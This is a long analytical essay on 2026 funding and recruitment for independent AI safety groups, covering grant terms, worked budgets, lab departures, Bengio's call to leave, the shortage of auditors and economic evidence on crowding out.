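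Some grants are for general support, which the group can spend on whatever its work requires, and others are for a single project or cost. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists both kinds. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $22.7 million in general support. The general support is almost exactly a third of a three-year, $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving has announced, so the funder is probably paying in yearly instalments. Instalments limit the funder's loss if a group collapses, but the group never has the whole sum at once.

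Resolution's grant has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". If Resolution reached the top of its hiring plan, 80 people, and each cost $400,000 a year including taxes, benefits and office space, staff would cost $32 million a year. The base could cover that for more than three years if Resolution bought no computing. The conditional money therefore probably matters most if AI-assisted research needs a great deal of computing, or if good researchers cost more than $400,000 a year.

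It makes sense for the funder to set conditions. After a year, it is too early to tell whether a programme in alignment theory will succeed, but the funder can see whether good people have joined. If they haven't, it can spend the $52 million elsewhere.

The risk is that a group hires people just to unlock the money. Suppose a grant releases $20 million once a group has 40 staff, and the group has 36 but can't find four more people it is excited about. At the same rate, four mediocre researchers would cost $1.6 million a year, so hiring them would look like a bargain, even though they would also take up their managers' time. Resolution's condition is vaguer, and "hiring success" could well include a judgement of quality. A condition based on computing has a similar fault if a group can meet it by running experiments it doesn't need.

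Sampura has a simpler grant, with $6.5 million in hand and $4.2 million pledged, rounded in its announcement to $7 million for the first year and $4 million to follow. The total is supposed to last about 18 months. If the founders offer anyone a two-year contract now, they are relying on the pledge being paid and on winning a grant they haven't yet applied for.

LawZero and FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, each raised about $30 million from several donors. FAR.AI's funding consists of commitments it secured during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), and it plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Trillium Labs started with support from Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, which helps to launch new AI projects. How much Trillium can do with this support will depend on the research it chooses. Complete post-training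 at the frontier is very expensive, but Lambert also sees many gaps in the open literature on post-training, and some may be cheap to work on.

| Group | Sum | Period | Average per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | — | — | $52m depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Sampura | $10.7m | About 18 months | About $7m | $4.2m is a pledge |
| LawZero, at launch | About $30m | About 18 months | About $20m | Several donors |
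| FAR.AI | Over $30m | — | — | Five principal funders |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m | 2 years | Over $35m | From Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI | $68m | 3 years | About $23m | Probably yearly instalments |

### A worked budget

Yoshua Bengio expected LawZero's first $30 million to pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*. That is about $20 million a year for a group that then had roughly 15 staff.

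The rest of this budget is invented. It assumes that an employee costs either $300,000 or $500,000 a year in total, a GPU rents for $3 an hour, and all money left after paying staff goes to GPUs. Running one GPU all year then costs 8,760 hours × $3, or about $26,000.

| Staff | Cost per person | Staff cost per year | Left for computing | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $300,000 | $4.5m | $15.5m | About 590 |
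| 30 | $300,000 | $9m | $11m | About 420 |
| 50 | $300,000 | $15m | $5m | About 190 |
| 15 | $500,000 | $7.5m | $12.5m | About 480 |
| 30 | $500,000 | $15m | $5m | About 190 |
| 50 | $500,000 | $25m | None | None; $5m over budget |

With 15 staff, more than half the money goes on computing whether each person costs $300,000 or $500,000. With 30 staff, moving from the lower figure to the higher one cuts the computing budget by more than half. That might not matter to a group of theorists, but LawZero is trying to build an AI system, and its researchers can't do much without GPUs. A funder that encourages higher salaries therefore has to offer larger grants as well, or its grantees will have less to spend on computing.

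LawZero's launch money would have lasted until about the beginning of December 2026 at $20 million a year. Before then, a grant from the Gates Foundation brought its total to over $35 million, according to LawZero, and the extra $5 million would last another three months at the same rate. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it more. BetaKit gave the amount as C$300 million in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), but LawZero's press release (2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" that amount. The maximum is about US$216 million, assuming an exchange rate of 72 American cents to the Canadian dollar. If spread over five years, which is also an assumption, it would give LawZero about US$43 million a year, roughly double its first budget.

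### What Coefficient Giving changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Resolution's grant is nearly as large as the 2024 total.

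The funder changed how it makes grants as well as how many it makes. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in Toronto 12 days after the first conversation. Its staff encourage existing grantees to ask for more money, including for computing and for salaries competitive enough to attract the best people. It also launched Project Tailwind to look for people who could start ambitious new safety groups, because it thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting one.

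Some researchers have benefited. Jain would probably be working alone on a small grant if nobody had suggested a larger one. Resolution can pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it won't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff. Apollo's argument that a nonprofit couldn't grow large enough looks weaker than it did in January, because Redwood Research, which does similar technical work, has since received its two-year grant of more than $70 million without needing investors.

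Speed also has drawbacks. Two people decide on a typical grant, so a weak plan is more likely to go unnoticed. That matters less for a small grant than for one that a group will use to hire dozens of people. The usual defence is that delay is also harmful if very powerful AI is only a few years away, and this is Coefficient Giving's first reason for hurrying. It adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if such AI took longer to arrive. It also expects to keep refusing many good proposals, so it has not simply lowered its standards to spend the money faster.

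Coefficient Giving's second reason is that a lot of new philanthropic money may be coming, and it wants groups to be large and experienced enough to use it well. Groups need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. That is true, but this reason depends on the later money arriving. As Stan pointed out, much of it depends on the stock market listings of AI companies. If those listings disappoint, Coefficient Giving may become the main supporter of a much larger set of groups than it planned for.

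The OpenAI Foundation could become a second funder on a similar scale. It planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). But that sum also covers work on biological threats and the use of AI in the life sciences, and some groups will hesitate to take money so closely tied to an AI lab.

### When the money stops

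If a group has 18 months of funding, needs six months to secure its next grant and wants to give staff three months' notice if it fails, it has to start raising money by the ninth month. By then, many of the first recruits have only just settled in and have few results to show. If a funder decides in six weeks, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution, the group can wait until the middle of the fourteenth month. Faster funding decisions may be the most useful change of 2026 for small groups.

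Apart, a nonprofit that runs short AI safety research projects, based its growth plans partly on the rise in its funding between 2022 and 2024, but the rise didn't continue in 2025. It advised other groups to track shortfalls at the foundations they rely on. It also said it should have relied less on the expectation that funding would grow as AI became more capable and safety more urgent. Funders and groups are now planning around much the same expectation. They have better evidence for it than Apart had, because Coefficient Giving has already increased its spending so much, but Apart had also had several good years.

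Arkose, which tried to bring experienced machine learning specialists into safety research, has announced that it is closing. A reader who thought Arkose was doing a good job replied that funders rarely explain why they reject a grant, which makes it hard for others to learn from the decision.

Resolution faces a different danger because all its money, though enough for years, comes from Coefficient Giving. If that funder changed its priorities or lost much of its wealth, Resolution would have to replace its entire income, and few other donors could give that much. Its founders plan to raise money from a mixture of sources once they can show that AI-assisted alignment research works. That order is understandable, since new donors will want results, but it leaves the group with one funder during its riskiest years.

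FAR.AI argues that having several funders lets it offer long-term positions and survive changes in the funding climate. But a group with many donors can still depend mainly on one. Epoch names eight donors besides Coefficient Giving, yet Coefficient Giving supplied about $48 million of the $50 million in donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch also earns some income from paid contracts and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that these will gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. However, the shares would lose value in a crash that hit AI donors, which is when Epoch would need the savings.

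Governments can replace a donor of almost any size. When LawZero launched, Axios warned that it might struggle to raise larger sums, and Bengio replied, correctly, that governments might be future backers. If Canada and Germany pay close to the maximum, most of LawZero's money will come from taxpayers. That is in tension with its stated reason for being a nonprofit, which was to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said the investment would strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity and help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". The visible results so far are an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which affect where LawZero works more than what it studies.

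## How independent groups recruit

Even well-funded independent groups can't match what frontier labs pay, and the gap is widest for a few famous scientists. Competition between labs in 2025 drove these scientists' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). The other figures below come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people who want to enter the field.

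| Post | Pay | Length | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, Berkeley and London | $1,250 a week | 12 weeks | $65,000 |
| LASR Labs, London | £15,000 | 13 weeks | £60,000 |
| Astra Fellowship, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | 5 months | About $101,000 |
| MATS Residency | Salary | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 |
| The most sought-after lab researchers | Hundreds of millions of dollars in total | — | — |

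The first three are training posts. The Residency is closer to a job at an independent group, because residents earn a salary while pursuing their own safety research. A resident at the top of the pay range would need about 700 years to earn $200 million. Very few lab employees earn close to that much, but ordinary staff also receive shares, which can make a nonprofit salary look small.

A group therefore has to offer something that a lab doesn't, and the most valuable thing is probably the choice of problem. Rishub Jain worked on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, before he joined the company's safety team in 2023. When his colleagues there lost interest in combining human and AI oversight, Google had little to offer him for that project despite its wealth. He expects to have more resources for it at Sampura than he had at Google.

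An independent group that lets its staff publish their findings offers something most labs restrict. Limits on publishing were what bothered Miles Brundage at OpenAI. Freedom to voice opinions is a smaller advantage, because lab researchers already have much of it. Curi describes largely freewheeling rules at the labs, where researchers criticise rivals and argue about AI policy on social media.

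The labs employ many of the best people in the field, but a researcher with an unpopular idea may prefer an independent group with a few colleagues who share it. A group's mission matters to researchers too, though labs also tell recruits that their work is important and that somebody careful should be doing it.

### Evidence that scientists accept lower pay

Economists call lower pay for a more attractive job a compensating differential. It is hard to measure in science, because the best researchers tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and comparing each person's offers with one another, so that differences in ability between people would not distort the result.

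An invented example shows why this helps. Anna can earn $150,000 at a firm that keeps its research secret or $130,000 at one that lets her publish. Ben, who is less experienced, faces the same choice between $100,000 and $85,000. Anna takes the job that lets her publish and Ben takes the other one. A survey of their salaries would show that Anna, who publishes, earns $30,000 more than Ben, even though both were offered less by the firm that allows publishing.

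Stern found that when one person had several job offers, the jobs with more room for science tended to pay less. The result held when he looked only at jobs outside universities, but it depended heavily on comparing offers made to the same person.

Stern's study is good evidence that some scientists accept lower pay for more scientific freedom, but weak evidence about how much pay AI researchers give up. He studied biologists more than twenty years ago, and none of them was turning down shares in a company that might soon be worth several times as much. Those with several offers were also probably stronger candidates than most. He didn't assign the offers at random, so the jobs with more scientific freedom may have been attractive for other reasons, such as security or shorter hours.

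An independent group only needs the researchers it hires to accept lower pay. Sampura needs a handful of people who care unusually strongly about human oversight, and they might give up far more pay than a typical biologist would. A group that wants 80 researchers will have to persuade some who care less, so it will probably need to pay more per person.

### What slows a departure

An employee's shares vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages, and anyone who leaves early loses any that haven't vested. Anthropic's staff wait six months for their first shares. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left after four months.

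Suppose a lab pays a researcher $400,000 a year and grants shares worth $1.6 million, which vest evenly over four years after a six-month wait. The researcher would get no shares by leaving after five months, but $200,000 worth by leaving after six. After that, moving to a job that pays $285,000 would mean giving up $515,000 a year in pay and shares. If the share price tripled, the loss would rise to $1.315 million a year.

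A rising share price also makes it easier to leave, because people who already own shares can accept lower pay. After two years, the researcher in the example would own shares worth $2.4 million at the tripled price. Independent groups therefore probably have a better chance of hiring people who have been at a lab for years than of hiring recent recruits. The advantage is smaller while a lab's shares are not publicly traded, since staff may not be able to sell them when they want to.

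Notice periods add a shorter delay. Most American employees can leave almost at once, but senior staff in Britain, where Sampura is hiring, often have to give a month's notice or more. These delays matter most to groups with short grants. If Sampura waited six months for someone to collect shares and work out a notice period, a third of its 18 months of funding would have passed.

Former lab employees remain bound by confidentiality terms after they leave. They can bring skills and judgement to a new group but not code or unpublished results, and may have to avoid some topics in conversation. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese newsletter article that draws on New York magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, describes harsher exit terms. These let people keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped similar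 terms in 2024 after they became public. A recruit bound by such a promise would be of limited use to a group that assesses labs.

Giving up shares can also make a critic more believable. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, its competitor, but his warning was about the whole industry.

### The departures of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week in February. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July while the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind over its defence agreements. He objected that Google had licensed its technology to the Pentagon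 without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Coxon's resignation in September drew the most attention. He was 27 and had worked on making AI more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. The work had once felt to him like other mathematical research, but by the time he left, he was frightened of the models the company would train next, or the ones after those. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views within a day. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute the rise in public concern about AI to both the post and the labs' chief executives, who were calling for a slowdown.

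Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before he wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He says he left because he wants governments and companies to be able to limit the pace of AI progress. He thinks the technical means are within reach but the political will is missing, and he doubts that it can develop while people outside the companies can't see what is happening inside them. He writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible.

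The eight people who spoke to New York magazine had left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared a loss of control over AI, some opposed military work, and some thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Most had known about the dangers when they joined but, in the newsletter's interpretation, had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

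Some of these motives help independent groups recruit more than others. Jain wanted to do a particular piece of research and Benton wanted to inspect the labs, so a nonprofit could offer each of them the job he wanted. Someone who leaves because AI is advancing too fast may not want another job in AI.

Most unhappy staff have stayed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 lab employees who signed a call for the means to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the call. Curi's October article describes what staff had achieved from within. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and employees say they helped move the company in that direction. But OpenAI fired the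 three safety employees the day before Curi's article appeared, which suggests that it would accept only limited dissent. OpenAI alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information.

### Bengio's call to leave

A week later, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to go. The open letter, Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". His argument has roughly four steps:

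1. The labs are in a race that could end in catastrophe, and their safety work is not slowing it enough.
2. Their chief executives can't or won't stop, because of shareholders, profits and fear of competitors.
3. Governments are unlikely to regulate the labs in time.
4. Independent groups offer another path to safe AI, but they need more people.

The letter is also a job advertisement. Bengio describes LawZero's government funding, mentions a plan to raise billions more and tells readers that what LawZero and similar groups lack is "time, and people like you". His interest in recruiting is a reason for some caution about his claims, as with a lab's claim that safety researchers do most good at a lab, though it doesn't make him wrong.

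Bengio anticipates the main objection and concedes that lab staff have access to far more information and resources than the public. But he replies that the companies' safety efforts sometimes conflict with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also repeats Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. He sees a similarity to his own past, when motivated reasoning let him continue work he loved.

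Whether the danger of the race is a good reason to leave a lab depends on who is leaving. Losing a rare expert in training larger models might delay the lab's next model, but if a safety researcher leaves, the lab may release the same model on the same day with fewer people checking it. The letter is therefore more persuasive for the first kind of employee, though LawZero presumably wants to hire both.

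Recruitment also depends on whether a job elsewhere can be more valuable than a job at an AI lab. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a move in the opposite direction, from a funder to a lab. Joe Carlsmith had led Open Philanthropy's research on how much was at stake in advanced AI. He left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave, a job no independent group could have given him.

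Bengio's call could help even lab researchers who ignore it. Researchers can change a lab's policy partly because the lab would struggle to replace them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers. A threat to resign is more believable when the researcher has somewhere good to go, so if LawZero and Resolution have well-paid vacancies, lab staff may gain influence without applying.

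### Where departing staff go

Nobody seems to have counted how many departing lab employees join independent groups, other companies or neither. Among the known cases, Benton went to METR, Jain founded Sampura and Adam Tauman Kalai helped to start RESI. Coxon had earlier moved between labs, from OpenAI to Anthropic. One person interviewed by New York magazine described a plan to refuse to take part, resign and tell people why, but had no idea what would come next.

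Well-publicized departures are a poor guide to what share of people leaving AI labs join nonprofits, since people who leave for another company seldom write an open letter about it. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year, ten explain their reasons in public, and six of those ten join nonprofits. A newspaper reader might conclude that most leavers join nonprofits, when the true figure could be as low as 6%. To measure the share, someone would have to list everyone who left a given set of teams and look up each person's next employer. Public career profiles might make this feasible.

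People also move between these organisations more than once. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre and ran the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy. Hedley now leads Guidelight, one of the organisations that Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* for their close ties to the industry. A count of moves from labs to nonprofits would miss most of that history.

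### How groups find people

A well-known founder can attract staff before a group has produced anything. Bengio has trained many of the people he now wants to hire at LawZero, which already had a research team when it launched. Recruiting this way is fast, but it favours people who know the founder or admire the founder's ideas. That could be a weakness in a group that wants to pursue several approaches.

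Merging existing teams, as Resolution's founders did, is also fast. The founders had already worked with some of their colleagues, so they needed much less time to find out whom to trust. But a group can do this only once or twice, and the teams' former employers lose them.

Resolution then opened its first public hiring round, two weeks after its launch. A public round can find good people whom the founders have never met, but someone on the team of seven has to take time away from research to read applications and test candidates. The group's name may help it recruit mathematicians, who are likely to recognize its references to a method of proof in logic and to resolution of singularities, a technique in geometry.

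Mathematics is a natural place for theoretical groups to recruit, and Daniel Murfet and Jacob Tsimerman both came from it. A mathematician's usual alternative is a university salary, so a group can make an attractive offer while paying far less than a lab. Mathematicians also have most of the prerequisites for ARENA, a four-to-five-week London programme that teaches engineers the skills for alignment work. The prerequisites are programming ability and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. Mathematicians usually lack experience of training large models, but this matters less for proving theorems than for checking a lab's safety claims.

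Fellowships let groups try people out. MATS, the largest and best-known of these programmes, gives each fellow a mentor, $2,000 a week for computing and 12 weeks to do a piece of research. The mentor sees how the fellow works, which is better evidence than an interview. But cleverhack notes that MATS mentors come from major labs and that fellows frequently take lab jobs afterwards, so a donor who pays for training to staff independent groups may be training the labs' future employees. The MATS Residency, which takes up to 30 people a year, is a more direct route to new groups because one of its three tracks can lead to raising money and launching an organisation.

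Competition for places is severe. The guide cites estimates that selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10% of applicants, and that Anthropic's own fellowship accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000. These rates overstate how hard it is to enter the field, because many people apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes and each programme takes 20 different people, each accepts 2% of its applicants, but 10% of the people get a place. Even so, many more people want to do this work than there are places. People with enough experience to run a project or supervise others are scarcer, and a 12-week course can't produce many of them.

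### The shortage of auditors

Groups that assess AI companies have the hardest recruitment problem, and new laws could make it worse. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires audits of large AI developers. Bramwell (2026) complains in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The law is fairly gentle, because auditors will check companies against their own promises.

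A Massachusetts bill would demand much more, requiring companies to have a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of their models' catastrophic risks about every four months, according to Irwin (2026) in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. Auditors would get early access to models and the power to question the companies. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many supporters realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance.

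Giving each of five companies a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic would take about 30 people, almost as many as METR employs in total. That is a small number for an industry this large, and Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that the challenge isn't insurmountable. But each person would need skills for which a lab might pay several times what an independent group does.

Auditors can't easily publish more evidence and leave the work to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expert judgement to interpret. Auditors also have to keep learning throughout their careers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

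People who have just left a lab are the obvious recruits, but they also have the most awkward conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines rules written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He objects that the rules' check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a lab offers an evaluator four times the evaluator's salary during the evaluation, and the evaluator writes a favourable report. The risk seems real for any evaluator whose skills a lab would like to hire.

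Closing these gaps would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. For example, a two-year ban on assessing a former employer would stop Benton from assessing Anthropic until August 2028, and by then much of what he knows about its safety work would be out of date. Requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and step aside while considering them would shrink the pool less, because it would exclude people only when a conflict arose.

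Members of Congress Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors. That would give the profession time to grow, but the government would have to hire from the same small pool of people, usually for lower pay.

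## How a new group can crowd out others

A new group crowds out others when it takes people, money or attention they would otherwise have had. Because few experienced people are available, the group's recruits often leave a gap somewhere else. A researcher who was about to change careers would have left that gap anyway, so hiring them isn't crowding out.

Crowding out is easiest to see when a group loses experienced people. A small group whose head of research leaves may have to drop a project even if it has plenty of money. Groups can also lose money if a funder pays for a newcomer and then has less to give everyone else. Beginners can lose places even when the new group hires no beginners, because a researcher who supervised three fellows at a nonprofit may supervise nobody after joining the new group. The vaguest form of crowding out is the loss of attention. Journalists, officials and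 foundation staff have limited time, and a famous founder can take up much of it.

Groups routinely compete for staff, and the field often benefits. Crowding out leaves the field worse off only when other groups lose more than the new group adds. Suppose a theorist at a nonprofit with no engineers spends half of each week maintaining software. A new group that has engineers hires the theorist, who now has twice as much time for research. The nonprofit then hires an engineer, who maintains the software better. The nonprofit has lost the theorist, but both people now have jobs that suit them.

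### Counting gains and losses

The comparison comes down to a subtraction:

Net gain = value of the new group's work − value lost where its recruits would otherwise have worked − value lost where its money would otherwise have gone

Others can judge at least part of the value of the group's work from its published papers, but nobody can directly observe the losses, because they depend on what would have happened without the group.

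Suppose a new group hires ten senior researchers, one from each of six small independent groups and four from safety teams at frontier labs. Let one unit be the research that a typical senior researcher at a small group does in a year. The new group has more computing and more colleagues to talk to, so each recruit produces 1.2 units there, and the ten together produce 12. Each small group loses 1.5 units, one from the researcher's own work and half a unit because junior colleagues get less guidance. The labs can fill gaps more easily, so they lose only half a unit per departure. The funder could instead have paid for other groups' computing, which would have produced another 3 units.

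| What happens at the six small groups | They lose | Labs lose | Other uses of the money | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fills the posts | 9 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Newcomers to the field fill the posts and make up two thirds of the loss | 3 | 2 | 3 | +4 |
| Two groups would have closed anyway, and their recruits would have left the field | 6 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Two groups close because of the departures, and each loses another 3 units | 15 | 2 | 3 | −8 |

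If nobody fills the posts, the field ends up slightly worse off, even though the new group has had a productive year. Filling them helps a lot, but only if the replacements come from outside the field. If one of the six groups hires from a seventh, the seventh has the gap instead. A group still loses half a year's work if it takes six months to find an equally good replacement.

Closures are hard to interpret. If two groups were about to run out of money and their researchers would have left the field, the new group has saved those researchers' work. It has saved much less if the researchers would have found jobs at other independent groups. If the two groups close because their leaders left, everyone else there has to stop work. An outsider would see two closures in every case, but the net gain could differ by as much as 9 units.

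Recruits' productivity is the factor that the new group's founders control most. At 1.4 units each, the group would break even without any replacements. Founders usually believe that their group will make people more productive, and they may be right, but it's hard to compare a researcher's output before and after a move. The size of the labs' loss is also disputable. Someone who thinks that labs' safety teams make little difference would set it at zero, and the group would then break even with the posts left unfilled.

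### When more money mostly raises pay

Extra money can buy more research only if somebody is available to do it. Suppose a field has 100 specialists who each earn $300,000 a year, for a total of $30 million, and funders raise their spending to $45 million. If nobody new can enter the field, employers bid against each other until pay reaches $450,000, and the field still has 100 specialists. Economists call such a supply of workers inelastic because it hardly changes when pay rises. If each 1% rise in pay instead drew in 1% more people, the same money would pay for about 122 specialists at about $367,000 each.

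Groups that get none of the new money are hurt most. A group with a fixed budget of $3 million could employ ten specialists at the old rate. If each specialist costs $367,000, it can afford eight, and at $450,000 only six.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American science. Most research spending goes on salaries, so he compared federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a survey of US households. His analysis covered 1968 to 1994, according to Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. During the Cold War, most federal research money went to Pentagon projects, so higher spending should mainly have raised pay for people with skills the military needed. Goolsbee found that pay rose with spending for physicists and aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical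 and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50% too high. If a programme's estimated effect was $100 million of extra research, the true amount would be about $67 million to $77 million, and the rest would be higher pay. Postrel writes that most of the money went into salaries, which is a stronger claim than these percentages support. But Goolsbee thought the effect reached well beyond the firms with government contracts. A computer manufacturer with no federal money also had to pay more for electrical engineers, so it could afford less research.

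The comparison between types of engineer makes the result more convincing, because a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached the civil engineers too. The result is weaker evidence about the long run. Postrel reports that Goolsbee accepted that subsidies can eventually encourage more people to become scientists, but thought that raising everyone's pay was a roundabout way to do it. Most innovation policy assumes that more demand for inventors will bring more people into science, as Dugoua (2025) points out in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*. Where it doesn't do so, education and training may be the more direct remedy.

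Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen later found evidence against crowding out. They studied government-funded research in rich countries over 23 years, according to the think tank ITIF (2021), and also used data on French firms. Governments may put money into industries that are already growing, so the economists relied on changes in defence spending, which have other causes. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, according to their abstract, as quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*. Employment in research also rose, so higher pay didn't explain the whole increase.

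Both results could be right. If an industry that receives money hires scientists from industries that don't, its research grows much more than the country's total. Alignment research is small enough to grow this way, by attracting mathematicians and engineers from elsewhere. Donors who care mainly about AI safety would be happy with that, even if mathematics lost some good people.

METR's experience suggests that suitable staff are scarce at present. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but that a lack of people held it back, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR was offering up to $503,000 a year. Coefficient Giving also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Vacancies at such high salaries suggest that another large grant would not quickly make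 METR much larger, though they don't prove that the supply of staff is fixed, since an employer with very high standards would also have unfilled jobs.

Goolsbee's argument applies only partly here, because donors are small buyers of AI skills next to the frontier labs, while the US government was a dominant buyer of some engineers' skills. Even a generous donor probably can't change what machine learning engineers earn in general. If a nonprofit raises its pay, it may just hire more people who would have gone to a lab, which is what Coefficient Giving wants. Crowding out is a greater danger among alignment theorists who don't want to work at a lab. Independent groups employ many of them, so a rich new employer could push up their pay and leave small groups with fixed grants unable to match it. Nobody seems to have tracked salaries at independent AI safety groups over time, so we can't yet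 check whether this has happened.

Another difference is that Resolution spends part of its grant on computing, which doesn't bid up anyone's salary and can make scarce people more productive. But Resolution still needs experienced researchers to judge which results are worth pursuing, and other groups want those researchers too.

### Whether a grant displaces donations

Economists have studied crowding out among charities in more detail than among research groups, but they have mostly looked at government grants. In the basic theory, if donors care only about how much a food bank can spend and the government gives it $1,000, the donors will give $1,000 less and the food bank will be no better off. In practice people also give because they enjoy it or want others to think well of them, so a grant should displace only part of their giving.

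*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) explains why the effect of grants on donations is hard to measure. After a natural disaster, the government and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as if grants attract donations. In an early study that dealt with this problem, the economist Abigail Payne estimated that donations fell by about half the amount of the grant.

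James Andreoni and Payne then asked whether donors were the ones who had changed their behaviour. In *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, they used several years of records from arts and social service organisations and found that charities cut their fundraising significantly after receiving a grant. Andreoni's explanation is that many charities set a target for the year and stop asking once they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar.

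Andreoni and Payne's later study, *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), covered more than 8,000 American charities and found that donations fell by about three quarters of the value of a grant. According to NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a charity that received $1,000 spent $141 less on fundraising and lost about $757 in donations as a result. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving about $41 more. Counting what it saved on fundraising, the charity was still about $425 better off. The estimates depend on which charities are sampled, but the study found that reduced fundraising accounted for at least 70% of the loss, and in some samples all of it.

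Evidence from Canada and Britain also suggests that grants don't put donors off. In Canada, private giving fell by nearly the full value of a grant, but the loss came from fundraising events such as gala dinners, and people who gave directly gave more. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants and compared charities that won with similar charities that lost. Some of the losers had slightly better scores than the winners, which made the comparison fairer. A grant raised a charity's total income, and the evidence that it attracted other money was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year. The benefit lasted well beyond the year of the grant.

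One likely reason is that other donors take a grant as a sign that somebody has examined the charity and approved of it. This should apply to a new AI research group, whose quality most donors can't easily judge. But the tenth grant is a weaker sign than the first, and a donor who hears that Resolution has $160 million may conclude that it doesn't need more.

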